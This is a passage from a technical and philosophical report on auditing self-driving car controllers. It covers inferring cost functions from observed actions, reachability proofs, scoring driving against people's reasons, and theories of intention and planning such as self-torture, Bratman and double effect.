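where $M$ and $b$ depend on the cost and the horizon. With $n$ state variables and $m$ action variables, $M$ has $mn$ entries and $b$ has $m$. An observer who sees $K$ actions has $Km$ numbers, and all of them, however many there are, follow from the $m(n+1)$ entries of $M$ and $b$. The observer can therefore recover $p$ unknown cost parameters only if

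$$p \le Km \quad\text{and}\quad p \le m(n+1).$$

If the cost has no linear terms, $b$ is zero and the second limit drops to $mn$.

For a car with four state variables, two commands and no linear terms, a full set of weights has ten numbers for the state, counting cross terms, and three for the commands. Fixing the scale leaves twelve unknowns, but the actions can reveal at most eight numbers. If the auditor has good reason to rule out cross terms, only five unknowns remain, and three observations might be enough.

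Passing both limits doesn't guarantee that the cost function can be identified. For an exact test, Jin and colleagues treat the unseen remainder of each plan as extra unknowns and write the equations that every optimal plan must satisfy. The cost function is identifiable if exactly one set of parameters satisfies these equations for all the observations. The equations are polynomial, so software can list the solutions when there are finitely many.

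More data often doesn't narrow down the objective. Two rules of the form $Mx + b$ that agree at two states also agree on the whole line through them. Objectives that fit the observed actions therefore give the same actions throughout the affine hull of the observed states, which is the line through two states, the plane through three states not on one line, and so on. Suppose a car's log comes entirely from driving at 50 km/h, and the objective may contain linear terms. Another thousand hours at 50 km/h can average out noise, but they can't determine what the car would do at 80 km/h. Objectives that fit the log may give different actions there, which differ by at most the distance from the hull multiplied by the size of the difference between the objectives' matrices $M$.

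If the observer knows the weights and only the linear terms are unknown, one exact observation gives the observer everything that can be learned from the actions. The observer still can't distinguish a linear term on the state from one on the action.

Jin and colleagues also simulated a controller that moves an object along a line. The state is the object's position and velocity, and the controller takes one action at each step. They recorded eight actions from a single run with a planning horizon of ten steps (eleven in this report's notation, which also counts the present state). From these actions they inferred the state weights, then predicted what the controller would do at 1,000 new states if its horizon were only four or two steps. For comparison, they fitted a linear rule directly to the actions and tried an older method that treats the eight actions as one continuous plan. The table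 gives the mean error of the predicted action. The noise in the noisy data had a standard deviation of 5% of the typical action.

| Method | 4 steps, exact data | 2 steps, exact data | 4 steps, noisy data | 2 steps, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective inferred with replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Objective inferred as one plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Rule fitted to the actions | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

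The fitted rule did worst because it has no horizon to change, so it predicts the old behaviour. An inferred objective is more useful, even though its weights were wrong here. They were wrong even with exact data because of the limit on $p$. The matrix of state weights has three unknown entries, but a linear rule with two state variables and one action has only two numbers. Many matrices therefore fit the data perfectly, and the search returns one of them. Which one it returns may be partly luck, since the replanning method's errors were slightly smaller with noise than without.

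Constraints and nonlinear dynamics make it harder to infer a controller's objective from its behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) notes that limits on states and actions make the controller's cost of acting piecewise quadratic, and that the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the horizon. A single inferred quadratic will therefore probably be inexact. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) warns that in nonlinear systems with random disturbances, an inferred cost may differ from the true one, though it can still produce a reasonable controller.

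### Three objectives behind one behaviour

If the observer doesn't know the horizon, even a system with one state variable and one action leaves the objective open. In the tripling system, with an action weight of 1 and no terminal cost, all of the following produce the action $-2.54x$:

- a state weight of 1 and a three-step horizon;
- a state weight of 5.5 and a two-step horizon;
- a state weight of −2.12 and an unlimited horizon, if the state must eventually come to rest.

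In each case the planner weights the next state by 5.5, and nothing else about the objective affects the action. Someone could watch this system for years, from every starting state, without learning whether the controller penalizes distance from zero moderately, penalizes it heavily, or rewards it.

Now suppose the auditor changes the dynamics to $x_{\text{next}} = 2x + u$ and gives the planner the correct new model. The table lists the gain, the number that multiplies $-x$ in the action. The last column shows the gain when the auditor instead keeps the original dynamics and adds one step to the horizon.

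| Objective | Gain with $3x+u$ | Gain with $2x+u$ | Gain with $3x+u$ and one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, three steps | 2.54 | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Weight 5.5, two steps | 2.54 | 1.69 | 2.79 |
| Weight −2.12, unlimited | 2.54 | No optimum | 2.54 |

The entry is missing because the controller has no best time to stop in the doubling system. With the weight of −2.12, each step at $x$ reduces its total penalty by $2.12x^2$. Holding the tripling system there takes an action of $-2x$, which adds $4x^2$, so staying away from zero increases the total. Holding the doubling system takes an action of only $-x$, which adds $x^2$, so each step the controller delays coming to rest reduces the total by $1.12x^2$.

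One intervention can therefore distinguish objectives that no amount of observation could, provided that it changes the planner's model. If the auditor changed the machine but not the model, the controller would keep applying $-2.54x$ whichever objective it had. An outside auditor who can change only the road or the load learns something from this kind of experiment only if the controller detects the change and updates its model.

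The auditor can also calculate in advance which intervention best separates the rivals. With $x_{\text{next}} = x + u$, the first two gains would be 0.60 and 0.85. This relative difference is larger than that between 1.50 and 1.69, so it would be easier to detect in noisy data.

### How far interventions can go

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards instead of costs, explains in general why interventions help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that chooses at random in each state but favours actions with better long-run results. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is a table of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. With 100 states and five actions, 100 of the 500 reward numbers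 remain free. The agent may favour an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in one environment.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover an agent's reward, up to an added constant, by watching it act on the same reward in two environments with different discount rates or sufficiently different dynamics. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) define "sufficiently different" as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check before anyone runs the experiment. They caution that small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank and make the check misleading.

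These results overstate what can be learned from the behaviour of most predictive controllers, because those controllers don't choose at random. An observer can infer how much worse an action is from how often an agent takes it, but a controller that always takes the best action shows only that the others are no better. Cao and colleagues also point out that many inference methods implicitly treat the agent as myopic. An observer using such a method would attribute early braking to an immediate reward for braking.

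Some terms in a controller's objective cannot be detected by any experiment on its behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified from behaviour in any number of environments if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does. A car whose objective penalizes every minute of rain drives exactly like one whose objective does not. Penalties for harms that the prediction model leaves out do not affect behaviour either, so an auditor can find them only by reading the program.

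Hard constraints are also difficult to distinguish from penalties. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) recovers forbidden regions from observed trajectories, but takes the cost function and the dynamics as known. If the cost function is unknown too, a car that never crosses a lane line may have a hard constraint against crossing, or it may have a penalty that the benefit of crossing has never exceeded. On a test track, an auditor can put an obstacle in the car's way and gradually raise the benefit of crossing. If the car crosses, the controller has a penalty, but a car that stays in its lane doesn't establish a hard constraint, because the penalty may be larger than any benefit in the test.

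### Exact control laws

An auditor can sometimes establish whether a car can ever leave its lane without determining the controller's objective, because the answer depends on the closed loop of car and controller. When the planning problem is small, engineers can solve it in advance for every state, a method called explicit MPC. With a linear model, a quadratic objective and linear limits, the solution divides the states into regions, and each region has its own rule for the control input, of the form $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the state.

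In the lane example, the car moves by $-0.6x$ when it is within 5/3 metres of the centre. Farther out, it moves towards the centre by the maximum of 1. The plans fall into five regions instead of three because the second move can also reach the limit. The rule gives the car's move at any distance, including distances that no log contains. Data from within 5/3 metres is more useful for inferring the weights, because farther out a wide range of weights produces the same move of 1.

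An explicit solution makes it possible to prove that a controller is stable and satisfies its constraints, as *Self-tunable approximated explicit MPC* (2024) notes, but the solution can have many regions. In a three-variable example, Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026), in *On Linear Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control*, found 23 regions when they divided a five-second plan into five steps and 77 when they divided it into ten. A continuous-time version needed only five regions. Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, counted 7,819 regions for a fifteen-step plan with four state variables and two actions, and up to 57,982 in randomly generated problems.

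A search through so many regions can miss some, and a control law with gaps can't be used to certify anything about the states in them. In one of the ten random problems, Mihai and colleagues' search missed 45.8% of the regions. They therefore test a point just across every boundary, and if no known region contains it, they compute the missing region.

Explicit controllers can plan further ahead when the problem has a convenient structure. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances*, Silva and Silvestre (2026) computed one that brings a spacecraft to a docking point. It plans 51 steps ahead, takes up 10.5 megabytes and returns an action in less than 300 nanoseconds.

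All such laws are exact for the model but may not be exact for the machine. *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming* (2026) approximates one continuous system by discrete steps in two ways and gets different boundaries between the regions. Neither approximation is systematically more accurate.

### Reachable sets and simulations

Reachability analysis tracks the whole set of states a system could be in at each step. Suppose the car in the lane example starts anywhere within a metre of the centre, and gusts can push it by up to 0.1 metres per step. Each step, the controller shrinks the offset to 0.4 times its size and the gust adds at most 0.1 metres, so after one step the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre. After two steps it is within 0.3 metres, then 0.22, and eventually about 0.17. These bounds hold for every starting point in that range and every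 sequence of gusts, which proves that the car never strays more than a metre from the centre.

Simulations approach the reachable set from the inside, as Silva and Silvestre put it. Each run shows one path the system can take, so a thousand runs without a violation don't rule out a path that violates a limit. Methods that enclose the set in a simpler, larger shape overestimate it, and the excess accumulates at each step until they can't prove that even a good controller is safe.

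Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, avoid the excess for linear systems with switching rules by describing a set with both continuous and yes-or-no variables. Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of convex pieces in the set, but the description grows only linearly. The software toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) uses such descriptions to represent a linear predictive controller exactly. It can also compute all the states that lead into a given set.

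Silva and Silvestre use the method to certify their spacecraft controller. They follow the reachable set until it lies inside a region around the docking point. In that region one linear rule applies and no permitted disturbance can make the spacecraft leave, so they don't need to check any further. The proof depends on a linear model and a known bound on everything the model leaves out. The certificate therefore covers only the last part of the approach, because the model's error over one step rises from 0.31 metres at a separation of 2 km to 115 metres at 100 km.

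For controllers with nonlinear or learned parts, exact reachable sets often can't be computed, so auditors have to rely mostly on simulation, which can still support a statistical claim. If 10,000 independent simulated trips produce no collision, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 trips, provided that the simulated trips resemble real ones. A risk limit of one in ten million per step corresponds to one collision in 278 hours. Showing at the same confidence that a car averages less than this takes about 830 hours without a collision.

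A car that waits forever behind a parked van never leaves its lane, so a proof that a car stays in its lane doesn't show whether its driving serves the people it affects. An auditor needs a different kind of check to find that out.

### Scoring the driving against people's reasons

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how well a trajectory fits the reasons of the people it concerns. The score is based on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires, among other things, that a system respond to those people's reasons. In the paper's example, taken from a real road, a self-driving Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist because double solid lines forbade overtaking, and a human driver overtook anyway.

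The simulated version has three parties. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver wants to avoid delay, and a cyclist wants a wide gap and no car close behind for long. For each party $i$, a function rates every moment of a trajectory $T$ between 0 and 1, and $F_i(T)$ is the average over time. The total score is

$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i F_i(T),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. The factor $B(w)$ is 1 when all the weights are equal and falls to 0 if any party has no weight.

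Suryana and colleagues compared four trajectories. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest, but small changes in the weights could change which trajectory scored highest. They stress that the result doesn't endorse breaking the law and that the framework offers no method for choosing the weights. The rating functions are also open to dispute. A police officer, for example, may think a driver either crosses a solid line or doesn't, while the policymaker's function gives partial credit.

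Two features of the formula limit what an auditor can conclude from it. First, averaging over time hides brief dangers. If the cyclist's rating drops to 0.2 for one second of a twenty-second trajectory and is otherwise perfect, the average is still 0.96. Second, $B$ depends only on the weights, so it lowers the scores of all four trajectories by the same proportion. An auditor can use it to detect a lopsided weighting, but it doesn't affect which trajectory scores highest unless it reduces every score to zero.

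The framework is still useful for making a trade-off explicit. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply it when approving a vehicle, without seeing the source code. An auditor can also run it in reverse to find which weights would have made the chosen trajectory rank first. This usually gives a range of weights, much like the family of objectives that fits a set of first actions.

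Suryana and colleagues score planned trajectories. For a receding-horizon controller, the auditor should also score the path actually taken. A car might plan at every step to overtake a cyclist one step later, just as the faulty machine kept scheduling its repair. Its plans would then score well while the car stayed behind the cyclist.

### After a change

Audit results apply only to the combination of parts that was tested, so a new horizon or a corrected model can invalidate them. A faster computer can too, because it may let the solver finish searches that it used to cut short.

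The quickest check after an update is to replay the log, giving the old and new versions the same recorded states and comparing their first actions. If an engineer has added a step to the horizon of the tripling controller, the action changes from $-2.54x$ to $-2.69x$, so the two versions differ at every state except zero. But the log holds only states that the old version reached. The new version may steer the machine to others, and the auditor needs new simulations or new reachable sets to cover them. The interventions that separated rival objectives are also worth repeating, because a changed objective may produce different actions only under those interventions.

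A controller that keeps learning in service may change after every trip. Its auditor then needs either the operator's agreement to freeze the parameters or a limit on how far they can move between audits, with tests that cover the whole permitted range.

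## Judging an outcome that no single step chose

An auditor may check a self-driving car's plans one at a time and find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the car crashed. The fault then seems to belong to the sequence of plans as a whole. Philosophers of action have long debated the same pattern in people, asking whether conduct over time can be irrational when each choice made sense.

### A car that can't settle on a side

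Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crate 40 metres ahead in the middle of a wide road. To get past, it must move 2 metres to either side, and it can move sideways at 2 metres per second. According to its prediction model, this takes one second, or 10 metres of road. The car replans every half second, or every 5 metres. Left and right score exactly the same, and the solver breaks the tie arbitrarily.

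The model leaves out the half second that the steering takes to turn, both at the first turn and whenever the planned side changes. The car goes straight on during that time, so getting round actually takes 15 metres.

If the solver picks left at 40 metres, right at 35, left at 30, and so on, each change uses up the whole half second before the next plan, so the car stays in the middle of the road and the two sides stay tied. The last chance to avoid the crate comes at 10 metres. The steering has just come across to the right, and keeping right would just get the car past the crate, but the solver picks left. That needs 15 metres. The model puts it at 10, so this plan predicts a clear pass, as the six earlier plans did. At 5 metres the solver finds no way round, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and hits the crate at about 23 km/h. Braking at 10 metres would have stopped the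 car in 8.3 metres, but it didn't brake then because the plan predicted a clear pass.

The collision took both a small modelling error and six changes of side in a row. With an exact model, the car could not have hit the crate, because after every step the rest of the old plan would still have led past it, and at 10 metres the solver would have found only the right side open. Even with the wrong model, a car that kept to its first choice would have been clear after 15 metres, with 25 to spare. If any one of the six changes had not happened, the car would have moved a metre to one side, that side would have scored better, and the planner would have kept to it. If a coin decided each tie, six changes in a row would come up once in 64 approaches on average, so ten test runs would miss the fault about 85% of the time.

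Even so, someone with the right model could identify the plan made at 10 metres as a mistake, whereas in harder cases there is no single step they could identify that way.

### Preferable steps to an unacceptable end

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised the best-known of them, which White (2015) quotes in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. A person agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week she may stay where she is or advance by one setting for $10,000, but she can never go back. Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, so each advance seems to earn her money without adding any pain. But at setting 1,000 she would be in so much pain, for the rest of her life, that she would gladly return all $10 million to have the device turned off.

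A longer horizon wouldn't help the self-torturer, because she knows from the start that the offers will keep coming and where they lead. She gets into trouble because her preferences are circular. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. No cost function over the settings can express these preferences, because it would have to give each setting a lower cost than the one before and still give 1,000 a higher cost than 0.

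An engineer who wrote an objective for the self-torturer would have to give up at least one of her preferences, because they form a circle. Suppose the engineer values setting $n$ at $10{,}000n - 20n^2$ dollars. The best setting is then 250, and setting 1,000 is $10 million worse than never starting, which seems about right. But at 250 the controller turns down $10,000 to avoid an increase in pain that nobody can feel. If someone with a bad back were in exactly that much pain, and a laboratory offered $10,000 for one injection that would make it imperceptibly worse, refusing would look absurd. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, require any solution to let the self-torturer stop somewhere in the series and also let her take the money when the offer comes only once. They call this requirement Non-Segmentation.

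Defenders of standard decision theory reply that her preferences only seem circular. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that she tries the settings many times and describes each one. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. This gap is evidence of a real difference in pain, which at some point outweighs the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that she must care about such statistics, and they offer a version where the reply fails. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of cancer. Each choice to smoke is then exactly like the last, so on the standard theory a person with stable preferences should either always smoke or never smoke. The theory therefore counts smoking a few and then quitting as irrational, though it looks perfectly sensible. Tenenbaum and Raffman say the same of driving slightly too fast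 to reach a meeting on time.

A receding-horizon controller is in the smoker's position because it applies the same exchange rate between risk and time each time it plans. It cannot accept a risk a few times and then refuse it. A designer might set the rate by asking people whether a one-in-ten-million risk of collision is worth taking to save a tenth of a second. People who say yes may still object to a collision every 278 hours.

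### Tenenbaum's extended theory

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the puzzle to what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Finishing a book takes many sessions of work, but no particular session is necessary, and the book has no exact standard of quality or deadline. On many afternoons the writer would rather read another newspaper article, and reading that one article won't keep the book from being finished, but a writer who followed this preference every time would never finish.

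They contrast a vague project with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Any shop will do, but someone who has passed six without buying milk must stop at the seventh. A vague project has no such last chance. The car and the crate are like the milk, because any earlier replan could have settled on a side, but the replan at 10 metres had to.

So Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a vague project imposes one requirement on the whole period and gives many permissions at individual moments. The writer must do enough work overall. She may work at any given moment even if she would prefer not to, but she doesn't have to work at any particular moment. If she never works, her conduct as a whole is irrational even though no single choice is. They call this top-down irrationality. The self-torturer has two vague projects, living fairly free of pain and earning a decent sum of money. She may stop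 at any setting that serves both well enough, and she fails if she stops far too soon or goes too far. A single offer to someone with a bad back doesn't threaten either project, so the person no longer has permission to refuse and should take the money.

Sergio Tenenbaum extended this into a general theory in his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*, which he summarizes in *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023). Decision theory evaluates choices by the agent's momentary preferences. Tenenbaum instead starts from actions that take time, such as baking a cake, and asks whether the agent takes sufficient means to complete them. A baker may stop to listen to the radio between whisking the eggs and measuring the flour. One more millisecond of radio never ruins the cake, but enough of them do. Tenenbaum concludes that how rational someone is over an hour doesn't depend only on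 how rational they are at each moment of it.

Tenenbaum rejects the objection that there must be a last moment at which the baker can stop listening, because the aim of baking a decent cake isn't precise enough to fix one. He concedes that people manage vague aims badly and often need what he calls intermediate policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. Stricter policies are easier to keep to but leave less room for everything else.

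A controller needs such a policy more than a person does, because it cannot depart from the plan that scores best. No single jolt defeats a vague aim like "keep the passengers reasonably comfortable", but the designer can turn that aim into a limit of, say, five hard stops an hour. The controller's state must then include the number of recent hard stops. Otherwise every new plan starts counting from zero, and a car could brake hard all day while each three-second plan stayed within the limit.

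### What the critics say

White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain when the permissions apply. Suppose a nearby power station is leaking radiation and the authorities advise people to leave. Staying at the office to work on an article is a step in a vague project, but it is plainly unreasonable, because leaving wouldn't harm the article and would probably lengthen the writer's life considerably. The natural rule is that one should take an option that helps one project a lot when the alternative makes no real difference to any. Yet this rule seems to require the self-torturer to take the money every week. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that permissions have limits, and mention a writer who keeps typing while a loved one is trapped in a burning building, but they give no general test.

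Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, shares much of Tenenbaum's outlook but presses three points. One is that a person can be at fault at a moment because of what they are in the middle of doing. Someone can be frittering their life away at three o'clock on a Tuesday, even if no act completed at that moment is irrational and an unexpected event saves them the next day. This point applies well to the car. An auditor who knows about the tie-breaking and the slow steering could say at 25 metres that the car is failing to get round the crate, even though it might still get round.

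Andreou also finds "good enough" too weak a standard. If stopping at setting 0 would be satisfactory and stopping at 20 would be great, stopping at 0 is a mistake. She proposes that when every option has a better rival, a rational agent should choose from the best category available, whether that is "great" or only "bad". Tenenbaum's theory partly answers this, because it allows results to be ranked by how well they achieve an aim. Someone who sets out to build a house should prefer bricks to straw even if a straw house would do. But this ranking applies only within one aim, and the self-torturer has to balance two.

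Tenenbaum gives the example of Larry, who can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He spends $200 on a ball and net, changes his mind ten minutes later, and now needs a $200 DVD on fatherhood. Tenenbaum holds that Larry isn't irrational unless such changes add up to an unacceptable loss. Andreou thinks he has made a mistake however small the loss, because he could have had either life without the waste. Her view is more useful for controllers. If a car with an exact model changed sides five times and then narrowly missed the crate, the outcome would be acceptable, but the changes recorded in its log would still be a warning.

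Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, questions whether people who put things off are failing at all. A writer who misses a deadline may have wanted the activity of writing more than the finished paper, or may have been protesting against the deadline. The writer might also say that they had given up the paper before it was too late. Haase reports Tenenbaum's reply to this last excuse, which is that the writer would then have kept taking steps towards an aim they no longer had, and that this is irrational too. Haase's doubts show how much a judgment of failure depends on knowing what the aim was throughout. That can be hard to establish for a person, but for a car an auditor can usually take the aim from the intended objective, which included not hitting crates from start to finish.

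### Plans that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a different remedy. He sees an intention as part of a plan, and plans have some inertia. Someone who intends to pass on the left has settled the question and doesn't reopen it without a reason. Bratman calls the opposite habit "brute shuffling", moving between incompatible commitments that seem equal or incomparable and dropping each in turn.

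Bratman recommends that the self-torturer decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25. When she reaches it, she will want to go on. She should then ask whether she would later regret abandoning the plan. He thinks she can expect to regret it, because if she doesn't stop where she planned, she has little reason to think she will stop anywhere before the end.

Engineers can get a similar effect by penalizing a plan for departing from the previous one. Suppose passing on either side of the crate carries a penalty of 10, and measurement noise shifts the computed difference by up to 0.5. An added penalty of 2 for changing sides keeps the car on its first side. If a pedestrian steps out on that side and its penalty jumps to 1,000, the car still changes sides. A penalty above 2.6 for dropping a scheduled repair would also have stopped the controller with the faulty machine from postponing the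 repair forever.

The comparison breaks down in several places:

- The controller still compares both sides at every replan and merely adds 2 to one of them. An intention closes the question. The nearer equivalent is a solver that searches only on the left until something new appears there, which also saves computing time. Saving deliberation is part of Bratman's case for plans.
- A charge can be outbid. In later versions of the puzzle each advance earns $100,000. A one-off charge of $150,000 for leaving the plan stops a controller that looks one step ahead, but one that looks two steps ahead sees $200,000 and pays. Expected regret works the other way, since looking further ahead brings the pain into view.
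- The charge needs a rule for when two plans count as the same. "Pass on the left" survives small corrections, whereas a plan in a controller is a list of numbers that changes slightly every time. A charge on every numerical difference makes the car slow to correct its steering as well.
- Nobody is harmed by a change of plan as such. The charge is therefore shaping, and the designer should leave it out when scoring how the car drove.

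Tenenbaum and Raffman challenge Bratman's account by asking what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, with more money and no more pain that she can feel. A rational person has good reason to expect that she will stop before the end, whether or not she has a plan. White adds that a self-torturer who never made a plan and went all the way to 1,000 would break no rule about revising plans. A penalty for switching plans has the same gap, because it does not stop a controller from making the same bad plan every time.

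White proposes judging each step by the plans that would have been reasonable at the outset, whether or not anyone made one. If the agent could foresee the situation, and nothing unexpected has happened since, it shouldn't take a step that no reasonable plan would have included. For the self-torturer, White tentatively adopts Erik Carlson's rule that she should stop at the highest setting she prefers to every lower one. Where she can't tell, she compares settings further apart, such as 0, 50 and 100. This rule passes the test of the single offer, because when the only choice is between 799 and 800, the reasonable plan is to take the money.

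It also gives auditors a usable check. They can take what the car knew at 40 metres, correct the model, and ask which courses made sense from there. None of those courses included a change to the left at 10 metres.

### Trolley cases

Much of the public debate about automated vehicles concerns a choice made in a single step. In a trolley case, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In one version for cars, the question is whether a car should swerve and kill its passenger to save five pedestrians.

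Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the trolley problem misdescribes how autonomous vehicles work. Roff expects them to rely on partially observed Markov decision processes, in which a system is never certain of its situation, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and chooses actions by their expected reward over time. Such a vehicle makes a long sequence of decisions, so there is no single moment with known outcomes at which a programmer could insert the right answer. A vehicle that learns would also have to practise the dilemma hundreds or thousands of times with the right answer labelled, and philosophers don't agree on what that answer is. Roff concludes that the moral questions lie in the objectives and value functions, for example in how a system trades comfort against energy, and in how the vehicles affect cities and people who can't afford them.

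In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) answers objections of this kind. He argues that trolley cases needn't occur to be useful, just as the ideal gas law helps describe real gases although no gas is ideal. The cases are meant to show which features of an act matter. Suppose a motorcyclist is sliding towards a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to do it. Most people would probably say that the car may brake instead, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die.

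Uncertainty doesn't change this, in Keeling's view. A car that maximizes expected utility picks the act with the highest value of

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i),$$

where $cr(\omega_i)$ is how probable the car takes the state of affairs $\omega_i$ to be, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the act would lead to in it. Trolley cases help to settle $u$, and the probabilities are a separate matter. Keeling concedes that they fail as a source of ready-made instructions for crashes, since a car won't know exactly who is involved or what their chances of survival are.

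The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Roff shows that a car can't carry out a verdict on a trolley case, but the objective functions that Roff wants people to examine still need content. Although trolley cases don't supply the weights, Keeling shows that they can supply some of that content, or at least rule out a cost function that counts only harm.

Neither argument settles how to turn a moral value for whole outcomes into a cost for single steps. Keeling counts how an outcome came about as part of the outcome. Whether a car killed someone or let them die may depend on who created the danger several seconds earlier, and a stage cost can reflect that only if the state records it. A trolley case also starts late, when the car is five metres from the crate and can choose only how to crash, so it leaves out the seven plans that brought the car there.

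Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, place the decision with the designers, who choose for all situations at once. Suppose a trolley case convinces the designers that they should save as many lives as possible. If training a fleet to handle dilemmas would save 40 lives a year but cause 50 deaths by making ordinary driving slightly worse, then by that principle they should leave the training out. A car might then hit five people where it could have hit one.

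The same reasoning applies to the car that never settled on a side. No plan called for the collision, but somebody chose a solver with an arbitrary tie-break and a model that left out the steering delay. If 10,000 such cars each met one crate a year, and chance decided the ties, about 156 would hit a crate each year.

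## Telling an intended harm from a side effect

No plan predicted the collision with the crate. In other accidents, the log may show that a plan did predict the harm and the car followed that plan anyway. An investigator then has to find out whether the plan depended on the harm or the harm was only a side effect. Moral philosophy and criminal law have long drawn this distinction for people.

### Two bombers

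The usual illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Even if both are certain to kill the same number of people, many think that only the tactical bomber may act permissibly. The terror bomber intends the deaths as a means, while the tactical bomber merely foresees them. (Someone who kills for revenge intends a death as an end.)

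The doctrine of double effect turns this judgment into a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

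1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions of the doctrine of double effect also require the agent to minimize the harm, and Michael Walzer argued that this includes accepting extra risk oneself. The tactical bomber therefore can't justify the deaths just by calling them a side effect.

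The best-known objection concerns how narrowly an agent may describe an intention. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says that the civilians only have to seem dead until the war is over, so their actual deaths are a side effect. If this excuse works, almost nobody intends to kill. But if people intend everything they know comes with achieving their aim, the tactical bomber intends to kill too. Logicians face the same difficulty, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that someone can intend one outcome without intending another they know to be equivalent.

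Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether the harm comes at least partly from that involvement. The terror bomber meets both conditions whether or not the deaths themselves are useful. But a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save the patient can meet them too, so Quinn's distinction alone can't settle what is permissible.

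Other critics doubt that intention explains the verdicts. Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so they may judge an act wrong before they judge the harm intended. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, argues that the two pilots' stories omit too many details, so something other than their intentions may explain why we judge them differently. T. M. Scanlon holds that a bad intention doesn't make a permissible act impermissible but does show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. Even on Scanlon's view, the distinction is useful to an auditor, because engineers can repair faulty reasoning in a planner.

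### Anscombe's question and Bratman's three roles

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe proposed asking agents why they act as they do. In her example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people inside. Each answer gives another description under which he acts intentionally. A worker who knows about the poison but only wants his wages would give a shorter series of answers. Asked why he is poisoning the household, he would say that he doesn't care about that and is just doing his job. By Anscombe's criteria he doesn't poison the household intentionally, though she added that this would not clear him of murder.

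A planner can't answer Anscombe's question, but an engineer can work out an answer by checking which predicted events make the chosen plan's cost lower than the alternatives'. She also held that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. A planner's record of its plans is probably not the same kind of knowledge.

Bratman asked what an intention does in later thought and action. In a passage in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, one of Bratman's bombers attacks a school and the other a munitions plant, and both know that the children will die. Bratman said that he was less interested in the moral principle than in the psychology behind it. Intending the children's deaths would play three roles:

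- It sets a problem. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance when they will be in the building.
- It rules out other options. The terror bomber won't order a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school.
- It guides the attempt. If the children move, the terror bomber changes course. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls this tracking the success of one's attempts.

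The other bomber does none of this about the children.

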